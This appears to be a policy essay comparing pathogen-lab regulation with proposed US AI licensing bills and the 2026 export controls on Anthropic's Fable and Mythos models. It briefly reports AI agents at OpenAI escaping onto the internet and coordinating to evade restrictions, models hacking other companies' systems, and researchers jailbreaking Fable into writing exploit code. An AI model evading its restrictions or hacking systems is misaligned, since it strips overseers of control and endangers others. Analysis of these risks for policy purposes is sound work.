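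Murano said she proposed such a large fine so that the laboratory could reopen sooner. CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) reports that she put the suspended research at 1% of the university's annual research spending of $570 million, or about $5.7 million a year. At that rate, the suspension of nearly eight months delayed about $3.8 million of research, almost four times the fine. The real loss was probably smaller, because the university could do some of the work later. Edward Hammond, who had directed the Sunshine Project, thought bad publicity deterred laboratories more than the fine did.

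### Why a laboratory might hide an accident

Laboratories may fail to report accidents because they are embarrassed, fear punishment, or could lose research grants. The threat of suspension makes this worse, because reporting an accident will probably bring investigators who might never have come otherwise.

Suppose reporting an accident would lead to a suspension costing a laboratory $2 million, while concealing it would cost $5 million if the regulator found out. The laboratory would then expect to save money by concealing the accident if it thought the chance of discovery was below 40%. At Texas A&M, the routine inspection missed the accident, which was revealed because an outside group happened to request the right documents.

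A regulator can encourage laboratories to report accidents by treating prompt reports leniently and punishing concealment much more severely. GAO pointed to aviation, where investigators study mistakes without blaming any one person. But officials can't let a dangerous laboratory stay open just because it reported its own accident.

Regulators also need to define exactly which events must be reported. Texas A&M said it had believed that it had to report only confirmed illnesses, and it questioned whether the workers with positive blood tests had picked up Q fever bacteria on campus. The CDC disagreed and published guidance on exposure in January 2008, nearly two years after the accident. By then the university had stopped reporting blood test results unless the worker had symptoms.

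### What the rules cost researchers

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, studied how research changed after Congress tightened the rules. They compared papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus from before and after 2002. As a control they used Klebsiella pneumoniae, a common cause of pneumonia that is not a select agent. They counted papers, authors and newcomers to each field, and used joint authorship to measure how much institutions worked together.

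The rules did not drive scientists away overall. Researchers in both select-agent fields published more papers after 2002, and more new authors joined them. More institutions took part, and they collaborated more. American researchers wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues, but foreign collaboration fell in anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. Author turnover rose in the select-agent fields but not in Klebsiella research.

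The largest change was in cost. According to Discover's *Study: Patriot Act Made Anthrax Research 5-6x More Expensive*, the number of papers for each million dollars of American funding fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola, while the figure for Klebsiella stayed the same. The funding behind each paper therefore rose:

Anthrax: from about $59,000 to $333,000, or 5.7 times

Ebola: from about $71,000 to $167,000, or 2.3 times

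Dias and colleagues put the increase at roughly two to five times. Elizabeth Casman, one of the four authors, said all the researchers she spoke to complained about paperwork.

The control helps to rule out changes that affected microbiology in general, such as rising salaries, but not changes that affected only select agents. The government increased funding for select agent research in the same years, according to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*. If some of the new money went into buildings, or to scientists who needed time to learn the field, papers per dollar would have fallen even under the old rules. The count also leaves out unpublished work. The rules probably caused some of the rise in cost, but the study can't show how much.

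Regulators weigh the burden on research when they review the list of select agents every two years. APHIS describes a working group that asked, among other things, whether keeping an organism on the list would seriously hold back research on the disease it causes. Three Brucella species came off the list on 16 January 2025, according to the State Hygienic Lab's *Brucella Removal from Select Agent List* (2025). A compute threshold would need the same kind of regular review.

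### Pausing a class of experiments

The Select Agent Program mainly controls organisms that already exist. The US government has used other rules for gain-of-function research, a loose term for experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread. In 2011 two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, announced they had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could pass through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work would help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

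In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for work that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked other researchers doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, later exempted 10 of them.

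NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing projects case by case. A department panel weighed risks and benefits before NIH paid for work likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen that had been altered to spread more easily or cause worse disease, and that was likely to spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill. NIH staff chose which proposals to send to the panel, and they sent very few. In 2023, GAO criticised the department for not explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant in its test for review.

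The best-known dispute over the definition concerned EcoHealth Alliance, an American group that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover the group's hybrid viruses, but told the group to stop and report if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In 2021 NIH said one hybrid had made mice sicker and EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which EcoHealth denied. NIH still held that the work fell outside the review framework, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people. Critics thought any experiment that made a virus more harmful to mice was gain-of-function research.

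The review framework governed decisions about federal funding, so privately funded experiments could fall outside it. In 2022, researchers at Boston University combined the Omicron spike protein with the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, compared with 100% for the original strain and none for Omicron. The university said it did not need NIH's approval because it had paid for the experiments itself, although NIH grants had helped fund the development of the tools.

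The government announced a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order suspends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy is ready, and ends such funding in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. The White House science office had 120 days, until September 2025, to replace the 2024 policy, but missed the deadline.

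The order covers research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks or achieves any of seven results, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts. The word "achieves" extends the order to experiments with unexpected results, but nobody can identify those in advance. Violators can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years, which is a weak deterrent for laboratories that don't want those grants. For research without federal money, the order called for a strategy and, if officials lacked the necessary powers, a proposed law.

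### Where the comparison with AI training holds

The pathogen rules support the argument that officials can check locks, staff and records before dangerous work starts. They also suggest that an AI authority should keep track of places where such work could happen. American law requires the agents to be registered, but not every laboratory able to handle them. In a 2007 survey by GAO, none of 12 federal agencies knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. In Britain, as GAO described the law in 2009, a new high-containment laboratory had to notify the regulator and get consent or a licence before starting work with certain pathogens, and inspectors usually became involved at the design stage. The data-centre licence that ControlAI proposes would give an AI authority similar early notice.

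It is harder to decide which AI projects need permission, because regulators can put Ebola virus on a list but can't list models that don't exist yet. In this respect a training run is more like a gain-of-function experiment, and American officials have argued since 2014 about which of those experiments the rules should cover. A compute threshold would avoid much of that argument, but compute is only a crude measure of danger.

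Stolen model weights are also easier to use than a stolen pathogen. A thief with a vial must keep the organism alive, grow it and find a way to spread it, while one with copied weights needs only suitable computers. Because copying leaves the developer's own copy in place, an inventory check can't reveal the theft, so an AI security condition has to control what leaves the developer's computers. A suspension would also need wider terms than one for a laboratory, which can lock its samples in a freezer. A developer that stops training can keep using the last saved version of its model unless the order forbids that too.

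In 2008, 242 institutions with laboratories at the second-highest containment level were registered with the CDC. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an AI authority could afford to keep inspectors at each one permanently. But these companies are much richer than most laboratories. A $500,000 fine would be about 0.3% of the cost of a $150 million training run.

Suspension would be a much stronger threat to a frontier AI developer than it was to Texas A&M. The university could do without 1% of its research for a few months, but a developer depends on its next model to keep its customers. The developer would therefore have more reason to obey, but also more to gain by hiding an accident. Withholding federal research grants, the method used in both gain-of-function pauses, would have little effect on a company funded by investors and customers.

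## Bills in Congress that would require federal permission

Frontier AI developers don't depend on federal grants, so Congress would have to pass a law to control their training runs. Members have introduced three important bills since 2024, but Congress has passed none of them. One would have let officials block the release of a finished model. Another would make developers submit models for government testing, and the latest would halt large training runs until a new department had written safety rules.

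### A power to block release

Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, and a bipartisan group of four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on 19 December 2024. The bill lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended.

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, under an official with national security experience. Eight agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, would each have lent it at least one employee. The office could also have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. This might have eased the shortage of expert staff that worries supporters of licensing. The bill authorised $50 million for this work.

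The office would have dealt only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and could not have required tests for any others. A model that resisted shutdown would have fallen within its remit only if that behaviour also raised one of the listed risks.

The bill would have applied to a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, it was general-purpose or built for a sensitive field such as biology, and people in the United States could use it. The last condition would have covered foreign models on sale to Americans. But nobody outside the company can use a model that is still in training. The sponsors evidently meant to include developers at that stage, because their definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run. A company's lawyers could still have argued that the law didn't cover an unfinished model.

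The security condition was more definite. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, would have worked with other agencies to set standards for protecting model weights and other sensitive information. Developers would have had to follow the standards and report on how they did so, and the office could have set up its own checks. But developers would not have had to pass an inspection before training, so one with poor security could have started its run and risked a fine. The bill set no deadline for the standards, although it gave the office a year to write most of its other rules.

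Owners of large data centres would have had to report each site's location and the owner's name. The duty began at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, the same level as in Biden's executive order. A data centre of that size could complete a run at the bill's threshold in less than two weeks at full speed:

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The reports would have shown officials where a large run could happen, but not whether one was under way. Chip sellers and cloud companies would also have had to check their foreign customers, but not American ones, and record who really owned each business and where it would use the computing power.

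The bill would not strictly have required a licence for any activity, but before releasing a model, a developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and send in the results with a written notice. The evaluation would have measured how much the model added to what a person could do without it. The office could then have opened a review, which it had to finish within 90 days, and prohibited the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the listed risks. The developer could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, and each of these could have taken another 90 days.

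If the office did nothing, the developer could go ahead. The bill did not expressly make the developer wait for a review to finish, though the office could have added a waiting period in its regulations. Without one, a company could have sent its notice and published the weights the same week, and thousands of people could have copied the model before officials prohibited its release. The company's own staff could have used the model without any notice, because the bill defined deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody.

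Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have risked up to ten years in prison. For other breaches, such as failing to report a data centre, the office could have imposed fines of up to $1 million a day.

### Compulsory testing by the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would put a different department in charge, the Department of Energy, and give it less power to refuse permission. The department would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, and developers of models above the 10^26 threshold would have to take part.

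Developers would also have to hand over whatever the department requested for its work, which could include the model's code, training data, weights, the software that runs it and details of how it was trained. Officials could then run the model on government computers without having to rely on the developer's own tests. But this would also give spies another copy of the weights to steal. Although the testing would be classified, the bill sets no specific standard for how the department must protect the weights, and no security standard for developers.

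The department would use red teams, groups of experts who look for a model's weaknesses by trying to get around its safeguards. They would have to be as skilled as sophisticated criminals or hostile states. Independent outsiders would also assess models where feasible. The programme would study a wider range of dangers than Romney's office would, including loss of human control and "scheming", which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate a system.

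After the tests, the developer would get a formal report on the risks, but the bill doesn't require the model to pass. A company that took part and supplied the requested material could release its model even if the report was alarming. Dean Ball's complaint that the bill creates a federal veto point therefore overstates the department's formal power. The department might have more power in practice, because the bill doesn't specify when a developer has finished taking part, and officials could delay a release for months by continuing to ask for material.

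The duty to cooperate could also begin during training, because the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run. Officials could then ask for records or a partly trained model and fine a company that refused, but they could not order the company to stop training.

The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, whereas Romney's bill made the same figure the maximum. A year of illegal deployment would bring at least $365 million in fines, more than twice the cost of the $150 million training run in Salvador's example. Whether that would deter a company depends on what it could earn from the model.

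The bill leaves the decision about a permanent licence to a later Congress. Within 360 days of the law's passage, the Energy Secretary would have to use the test results to recommend a system of federal oversight, covering licensing, certification and the monitoring of AI hardware. The programme would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

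The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill as a foundation for governing AI and a way to keep the government informed as the technology changes quickly. The post gives its author's views, not those of the team or its parent, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The bill's testing programme has another route through Congress, since the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, lists a programme with the same name, in the same department, in her own package of AI legislation.

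### The ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further than either of these bills. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would permanently ban certain systems, temporarily pause large-scale development, and create a federal department to enforce both measures.

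The sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence in those three weeks. The first summary from Sanders and Casar covered AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their second press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A system that only matched human performance would have been illegal under the first wording but not the second. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

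The first summary included AI that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. Otherwise, a developer could stop training just below that level and let a customer do the rest. The U.S. Senate text of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has similar wording in its definition of superintelligence, but that definition guides a study and carries no prison penalty.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. A Hong Kong news report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, also lists evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. According to HK01, the bill would also prohibit people from owning or funding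 a banned system, so it could affect investors as well as engineers.

This part of the bill could affect companies well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Sanders and Casar argue that today's models have hacked into other companies' systems and helped create new viruses. If they are right, some existing models may already have forbidden characteristics. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that developers might be able to keep these models if they alter them. But researchers would first have to find a reliable way to remove an ability such as deception.

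### The pause on large training runs

The pause would apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard, and the new secretary would adjust this figure every year. Under Romney's bill, the Commerce Secretary could only recommend changes to Congress. An annual adjustment would let the department keep up with better training methods, but it would let one official decide how much of the industry needed supervision.

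The threshold is low compared with the computing power that large developers now have. A data centre just big enough to report under Romney's bill could reach it in little more than a day at full theoretical speed:

10^25 / 10^20 = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already on the market. Unlike a limit on new training runs alone, this would prohibit a company from making an existing model more capable through many small rounds of post-training if the model was already above the threshold. It would also prohibit an outside firm from fine-tuning such a model, even with very little computation of its own.

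A ban on modification could also stop developers from making a model safer. If users find a way around a model's safeguards, developers usually respond with more fine-tuning. Reports on the bill don't mention an exception for safety repairs. Without one, the developer would have to rely on filters outside the model or withdraw the model from sale.

The pause would last until the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules, so its length would depend on the president, who would appoint the secretary. A president who opposed AI development could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who favoured it could shorten the pause by quickly appointing people who would write weak rules. A fixed end date would prevent an indefinite pause, but would give companies a reason to obstruct the rules until then.

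### Whether training itself would need permission

Press accounts differ on what permission companies would need after the pause. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times mentions only federal approval before deployment. Roll Call reports that a company would submit its plans to the department before development and get final approval before releasing the model to the public. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute an advanced model and approval to deploy it. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, also describes a permit to work on advanced AI.

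The Associated Press may have left out the earlier step, in which case a company would need permission at both stages, much as in Salvador's plan. But Roll Call's account would also fit a law that required a company only to submit its plans before training, without waiting for an answer. The sponsors promise "model review processes" for both development and deployment but don't explain who must approve what. The accounts agree that a company would need approval before release but leave unclear whether it would need permission to train.

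This matters most for a developer that intends to keep a model for its own use, since a rule that covers only deployment might never apply. The uncertainty does not matter during the pause, when training a covered system would be illegal.

### Inspections and punishments

AI companies would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, according to Wilkins. Inspectors could check whether a training run matched the developer's plans. Tom's Guide reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it inoperative. Such an order could go further than suspending a pathogen laboratory, since a suspended laboratory keeps its samples. It would have little effect on a model whose weights were already public.

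Company decision-makers, and people acting outside any company, could face up to 20 years in prison for recklessly breaking certain provisions. In criminal law, recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk one knows about. Romney's bill would have punished only those who knowingly released a prohibited model. The lower standard of recklessness makes sense for a ban on superintelligence, since an executive could rarely be certain in advance that a run would produce it. But it could make staff reluctant to write down their fears about a model, because prosecutors could use what they wrote as evidence.

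Employees who don't make the company's decisions would face a ten-year ban from the industry instead of prison, according to HK01. A ban that long could end a career because the field changes so quickly.

A company could lose its authorisation to operate, forfeit its intellectual property and other assets, or have to dissolve. MeriTalk explains that dissolution would cancel the company's charter and permanently end its business. But unless the government also seized the model weights and computers, another firm could buy them and continue the work. Forfeiture may therefore matter more than dissolution, which the sponsors advertise as a "corporate death penalty".

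### What has happened since the November elections

The incoming Congress does not meet until January 2027, so its future majority has made demands but has not yet voted on anything. On 4 November, the day after Democrats won both chambers, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor of the House bill, called for a pause, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence on "day 1". Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, complained at a press conference that Republicans had let the AI industry "run wild", according to Wilkins.

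Wilkins says the bill is gaining momentum but that moderate Democrats may not support it. Neither statement shows that the bill has won over anyone who opposed it before the election. Voters did approve many local restrictions on data centres. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that about 33 restrictive measures passed, out of about 45 measures on the ballot. But Landes points out that these campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so the votes don't necessarily reflect opinions about superintelligence.

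Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November. If this Congress doesn't pass them in its last weeks, they will expire, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them and could change the definition or the threshold. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he could veto the bill. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.

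Milder bills have broader support. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Democrats may therefore turn first to a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which relies on disclosure and a power to intervene.

### The case for a ban and a pause

Supporters argue that AI companies have already lost control of models far weaker than the ones they hope to build. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into other companies' systems. In the July incident at OpenAI, more than 1,000 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages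 and worked together to get around their restrictions. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. A company that takes days to notice that its test models have escaped cannot credibly promise to contain a much more capable one.

Sanders's office quotes earlier commitments by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to halt or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and accuses all three of failing to take meaningful steps to honour them. Each company now interprets its own commitment, whereas a law would make stopping a duty enforced by someone else. Casar has said that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck, and he told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk.

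A law could also pause training at all American developers at once, which no company can do alone. A developer that stops on its own may lose customers and staff to rivals that continue, so even executives who want to slow down have a reason to keep going. Under a pause, no American developer would have to trust the others to stop, and the government would have time to write rules before the next generation of models arrived.

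Supporters want to act before training because some failures could permanently leave people unable to control an AI system or switch it off. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement supporting the bill that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome if development continues as it is going now. Both statements appear in the Los Angeles Times.

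These employees' support is harder to dismiss because they see the technology more closely than most politicians do and are criticising an industry that pays them. Still, a few signatures can't show what most of their colleagues think. The incidents are stronger evidence because they show that companies have failed to contain models during testing. That justifies strict rules on testing and internal use, but to justify a halt to training, supporters must also show that developers couldn't fix these failures while training continued.

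### A definition that nobody can test

Critics can object that no test could establish whether a developer had built a superintelligence. The second version of the definition depends on which domains count, how many make up "most", and which people serve as the comparison. Suppose testers agree on 100 domains, and a model beats the average adult in 80 of them but leading specialists in only 20. The model would be illegal if the law's standard is the average adult, but legal if it is leading specialists.

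Testing whether a model could disempower humanity is even harder, because evaluators can't safely ask it to overthrow the government and see whether it succeeds. They could test separate skills, such as hacking or deceiving people, but they would have to guess whether the model could combine them into a successful plan.

The sponsors can reply that the list of precursor characteristics gives officials something to measure. Testers can order a model 1,000 times to shut down and count how often it resists. But some items on the list are vague. Almost any chatbot can deceive a person if a user asks it to bluff in a card game, so the department would have to decide what kind of deception the law forbids.

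The objection is much weaker against the pause, which depends only on computation. Under the ban, a developer could not know in advance whether a run would lead to a 20-year prison sentence. If Congress wants to keep the ban, it could limit criminal penalties to people who disobey a specific order from the department, so that they would know exactly what is forbidden.

### Work that moves abroad

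Trump describes AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If American companies stopped training while Chinese companies continued, China could take the lead without anyone being safer. American developers might also move their research to a country without a pause. According to Roll Call, some people in the tech industry have objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

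The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide. It also calls for export controls and coordination with allies. Sanders has urged Trump to agree on limits with President Xi Jinping of China. Moving a frontier developer abroad would be difficult in any case, because the company would need thousands of advanced chips, a reliable power supply and staff willing to leave.

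But the domestic pause would not wait for these agreements, so the United States would face its disadvantages immediately. Foreign governments might decide they could benefit from American restraint without offering any of their own. A president could use the pause as an opening offer in negotiations, but the offer would be more persuasive if American law set out what would happen if other countries refused. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban, saying the problem needed a more measured approach.

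### Benefits that arrive late

A pause would also delay useful models. The threshold is based on the number of operations, whatever the model is for, so it would stop a large model intended for medical research as readily as one designed to write advertisements. The delay would harm patients who might have benefited from an earlier discovery, although nobody could identify them.

Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he speaks enthusiastically about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. Specialised scientific models often need much less computation than general-purpose ones, and researchers could keep training models below the threshold. People could also keep using advanced models already on the market, unless the ban on dangerous characteristics applied to them, but these models would gradually go out of date because developers could not modify them.

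Whether the delay is worth its cost depends on how much it reduces the danger. Suppose a year's pause would cost society a certain amount in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much. The pause would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 1,000:

Required reduction in risk = cost of delay / cost of catastrophe = 1 / 1,000 = 0.1 percentage points

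Supporters of the bill would say that this is a very small reduction to ask for. The dispute is mostly about what the government would do with the time, because critics can accept the arithmetic and still oppose the pause if they think it would only move dangerous training to another country, or if they expect companies to resume after a year with the same methods and more chips.

### Constitutional limits on permits for AI research

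A company that could not get a permit would probably sue. Its free-speech argument would rely on the courts' strong dislike of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission to publish. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule that required a licence to export encryption code, even by publishing it online. A federal appeals panel agreed with him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rule before the court decided again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

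A training run may not count as speech even if source code does. People write source code and other people can read it, whereas a training procedure produces model weights, which are numbers that nobody can read as an argument. Even when code counts as speech, the government can sometimes restrict what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted the program's function and not its message. A compute threshold doesn't depend on a message either, so the government would have a better chance of defending a limit on large runs than a rule that stopped scientists from publishing their research. Its chance of defending a limit on publishing weights would be somewhere in between.

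If a court treated a permit as a restriction on speech, it would look closely at the procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law partly because it did not guarantee a prompt decision by a judge. Romney's bill would have been vulnerable on this point because it set up successive 90-day reviews and an appeal to a cabinet secretary.

The definition of superintelligence creates a separate problem, because a criminal law must give people fair warning of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime presented a "serious potential risk" of injury, after judges had failed for years to apply those words consistently. A defendant accused of recklessly building an AI that exceeds people "across most domains" could argue that this wording is also too vague.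 A law based on a published compute threshold would avoid this problem.

Inspections raise questions under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to challenge a demand for their guest registers before the city punishes them for refusing. Officials have more freedom to inspect closely regulated industries, but the Court said it had recognised only four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. Congress would be unwise to assume that the Court would add AI. A law that gives the secretary complete access to a company's systems should therefore provide for warrants or a quick hearing, even though this would make surprise visits harder.

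Developers might also claim compensation for giving up their weights and code. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. But it rejected Monsanto's claim over pesticide data the company had submitted after Congress had made clear how officials could use and disclose them. The Energy Department's demands under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be easier to defend if the law set out in advance what officials could do with a model and who else could see it.

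Finally, judges would not have to accept the new department's reading of an unclear law, even a reasonable one, because *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires courts to interpret statutes for themselves. Congress can still explicitly let an agency fill in details, as the Sanders–Casar bill reportedly does by letting the secretary adjust the compute threshold. But it must give the agency a principle to follow, such as an instruction to lower the threshold as training methods improve.

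## The 2026 export controls on Claude: approval without a licensing law

In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, even though Congress has not passed a licensing law. Anthropic had already finished both models, so the case concerns release rather than training, but it shows how developers behaved when the government could stop a model.

The department used export controls, which normally require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive goods or know-how abroad. Anthropic obeyed within hours, negotiated instead of suing, and was free to restore the models 18 days later. OpenAI, which was about to launch a new model, agreed to release it first to a small group of customers.

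### A voluntary review

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that it raised fears of a wave of hacking. The White House drafted an executive order in response. It nearly issued the order in May but held back over worries about innovation, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

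President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, giving agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether a model still under development fell into this category. If it did, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

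The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. Because the test is secret, a developer can't work out in advance whether a training run will produce a covered model, as it could with a compute threshold.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that developers could decline to take part, that the definition might be too narrow and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that hackers might target the sensitive model details the government collected.

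The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to the section that sets up this scheme, and another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic had shown to the government before release. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations, which used it to defend computer systems.

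Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including foreign employees of the company. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not give details of the security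 concern.

Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic could have applied for individual licences through a government website. But Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, far too many to license one by one.

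Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Cyber Security News reported that over 80 security specialists, including senior figures at Nvidia and Adobe, sided with the company in an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

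Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. He let more than 100 American companies and agencies on an approved list use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list was much easier to administer than the original order, because Anthropic only had to know which organisation a user worked for. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

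On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), put no limit on who could receive them. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. But Mythos stayed restricted to American organisations while Anthropic discussed foreign partners with the government, so officials still influenced who could use it after the legal requirement ended.

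### OpenAI's smaller launch

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch, according to a news report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government had delayed the full release by at least 12 days without issuing an order.

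The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing fits, but OpenAI was already working with the government and might have accepted a short delay anyway.

The threat became clearer in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, described what could happen to companies that did not follow the voluntary process. He told a House committee that companies now knew officials had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). A developer that believes him has much the same reason to wait for officials as it would under a law requiring approval before release.

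The threat of a shutdown can't deter developers from skipping review through lost days alone, because a developer that skipped a 30-day review and then lost 18 days to a shutdown would still be 12 days ahead. But developers can't count on a shutdown lasting only 18 days, and losing a model harms customers who have built products on it far more than a late release does. Cooperation didn't fully protect Anthropic, since officials had seen Fable before its release and still stopped it.

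The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether officials treat rival companies alike, and new developers can't read the rules they are supposed to follow.

### What a developer must know about its users

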